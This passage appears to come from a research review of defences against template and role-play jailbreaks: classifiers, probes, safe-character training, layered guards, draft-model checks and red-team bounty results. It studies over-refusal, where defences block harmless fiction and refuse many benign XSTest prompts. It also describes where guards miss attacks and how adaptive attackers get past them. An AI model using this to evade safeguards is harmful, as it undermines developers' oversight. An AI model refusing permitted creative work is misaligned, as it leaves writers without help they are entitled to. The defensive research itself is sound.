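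Hidden State Guard did best by a wide margin. This fits the evidence that a request's harmfulness can often still be detected in a model's internal state after a template has removed the refusal. However, Xu and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts of every kind produce internal states far from those of ordinary prompts. The classifier may partly be detecting that a prompt is unusual, so it could also flag harmless fiction. They measured its effect on harmless use with mathematics and logic tasks, which would not reveal this problem.

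### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

A template can change the setting of a request, but a useful answer still has to contain the information that the attacker wants. A classifier that checks the bookshop chatbot's replies for endings should catch one whether it appears in a radio play or a reading group.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Anthropic to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers of each kind. Programs then translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques, while another model generated new attacks. The classifiers therefore learned from templates as well as plain requests.

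One classifier examines the prompt. Another examines the response as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the response. If the software checked only the finished text, many users would see part of a harmful answer before it could be blocked.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. No one got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and no one got more than six answered in detail similar to the unprotected model's.

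The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second version. In automated tests with jailbreaks unseen in training, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model required 23.7% more computing. Anthropic later reported that participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewarded people for breaking the system, had found one universal jailbreak.

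In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that makes three changes:

- A classifier evaluates the response together with the prompt, because some responses are recognisable as harmful only in context.
- A cheap classifier screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached this second stage.
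- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, reads the internal states that the target model computes anyway, so it adds almost no cost.

If *h* is the model's internal state at a token, and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned numbers, the probe averages its scores over the last *M* tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w\cdot h_{t-k}+b\right)$$

Averaging prevents one alarming word from stopping a harmless answer. If the bookshop chatbot mentions a funeral in passing, the score might jump for a token, but it would stay high only if the reply went on to describe how the book ends.

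The final system screens conversations with the probe, then uses the probe and a separate classifier together to make the decision. It uses about one-fortieth as much compute as a single large classifier that evaluates every conversation, and it flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

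The evidence that each change made the system harder to break is less clear. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the older design, and two in 226,000 queries to the version that evaluates prompt and response together. At the older rate, they would have found about four on average in the smaller test, and two or fewer about one time in five.

These tests concern universal jailbreaks for weapons questions. They don't measure how often a search that writes a new template for each request would get that request answered, and the classifiers don't cover the other subjects on which templates still work.

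### Training a safe character

Role-play templates exploit a model's tendency to take on new characters. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to use this tendency as a defence by training a safe character into the model.

1. A language model wrote a description of a fictional person who is honest, kind and able to do most tasks.
2. Playing that person, the language model answered about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of values.
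3. It rewrote the questions as everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbours, and answered those too.
4. The researchers added 240 refusals of harmful requests, written in the same character, and fine-tuned the target models on the whole set.

They compared this with ordinary refusal training, which paired the same harmful requests with standard refusals and added general conversations to make the training sets equally long. The table shows how often DAN-style templates succeeded. The first four models are base models or close to them, and developers had already trained the last two to follow instructions safely.

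| Target model | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Safe-role training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC-4B | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

Safe-role training did better than ordinary refusal training on three of the four base models, but worse on both models that already had safety training. Pang and colleagues suggest that these two models already have a settled character, which the new training has to change rather than create. The method therefore looks more useful early in a model's development than for fixing a finished model.

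Describing the safe character in LRC-4B's system prompt lowered the average attack success rate across five sets of harmful requests only from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training the character into the model lowered it to 18.8%. A description in the prompt has to compete with the attacker's template, which is also in the prompt.

### Combining several guards

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences that a developer can add without changing the model. Some check the prompt, some alter it, and some check the response. Luo and Han first ran 19 attacks on undefended models and chose five to represent the rest. Two involve optimised token suffixes, and three are readable. The researchers left out persona templates such as DAN, which succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than the plain requests did.

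On the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5, a perplexity filter removed 19.2% of the attacks' successes on average, while the best single classifier removed 79.9%. Altering the prompt with one method removed 2.1% to 18.1%. Luo and Han then combined defences and recommended three of the combinations. The table gives the share of successes that each combination removed on these models and on two newer ones.

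| Combination | Older models | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt checks | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | None |
| Two prompt checks and two response checks | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 0.5 seconds |
| Two prompt checks, an altered prompt and three response checks | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 2.2 seconds |

Different guards miss some of the same attacks, which limits the benefit of adding layers. In the second combination, the prompt checks alone removed 82.3% of successful attacks and the response checks alone removed 83.7%. Together they left 5.4%, compared with the roughly 3% expected if their misses had been independent.

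### Trying the prompt on a small model first

Checking a response takes time because the target model has to write it first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes a faster check that relies on jailbreaks transferring between models. A tiny model, with about 1/500 as many parameters as the target, writes 20 draft answers to the prompt. Llama Guard 2 examines the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of them are unsafe. The drafts are often poor answers, but no user sees them.

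Using the drafts reduced missed GCG attacks by 57% and missed AutoDAN attacks by 7.74%, compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone. AutoDAN's readable prompts transferred to the small models less often than GCG's suffixes did, which makes the method weakest against templates. Most comparisons between larger models have found the reverse pattern of transfer. The check took at most 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a complete response took more than five minutes on one target model.

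### The cost to harmless fiction

Defences against role-play templates can also block harmless role-play, such as a novelist creating a convincing villain or a teacher having students question a fictional criminal. Most studies measure refusals on other kinds of harmless prompt, and many use XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Harmless prompts | Share that the defence affected |
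|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Writing, reasoning and general knowledge | 12% blocked |
| Draft answers | Writing, reasoning and general knowledge | 2% blocked |
| Luo and Han's combinations | XSTest | 1.2% to 8.0% blocked |
| Safe-role training | XSTest | 34% to 64% not fully answered |
| Ordinary refusal training | XSTest | 43% to 76% not fully answered |

Luo and Han found that their combined defences had blocked requests such as one for a fictional character's credit card details. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that defences can get in the way of fiction. Luo and Han argue that such cases barely affect users, because the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same. But a crime writer would run into them far more often than the average user.

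For the same reason, a low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a harmless thriller about a chemical attack, and a classifier blocks half of these conversations. That would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, which is as much as the newest constitutional classifiers flag in total. Nothing suggests they block thrillers this often, but the overall rate can't rule it out.

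It is unclear whether a model can still play a cruel character after safe-role training gives it a fixed kind one. Pang and colleagues found no loss in reasoning or knowledge, but they did not test fiction. Draft answers could also cause trouble, since a tiny model with little safety training may write an unsafe draft when asked for a harmless murder scene.

A better test would put harmless requests inside the same templates as harmful ones. The researchers who traced role-play inside four open models did this, and found that editing the model's internal state to restore refusals often blocked the harmless requests too.

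### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence being tested. Pratap and colleagues chose public prompts deliberately, reasoning that a defence that fails against off-the-shelf attacks would not do better against adaptive ones. This reasoning holds for defences that fail, but passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a defence works. Pang and colleagues used fixed templates, and Luo and Han acknowledge that, because they chose their attacks using undefended models, they may have missed those that work best against a particular defence.

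The paper that proposed draft answers discusses adaptive attacks but doesn't test any. It argues that an attacker would struggle to optimise one prompt against both models because they divide text into different tokens. This is an obstacle for token-level search, but template methods such as PAIR revise ordinary sentences and don't need the models to share a vocabulary.

The constitutional classifiers have had the most demanding tests, because attackers knew that safeguards were in place and could revise their attacks for days. In the bounty programme, no single jailbreak got the two-stage version to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.
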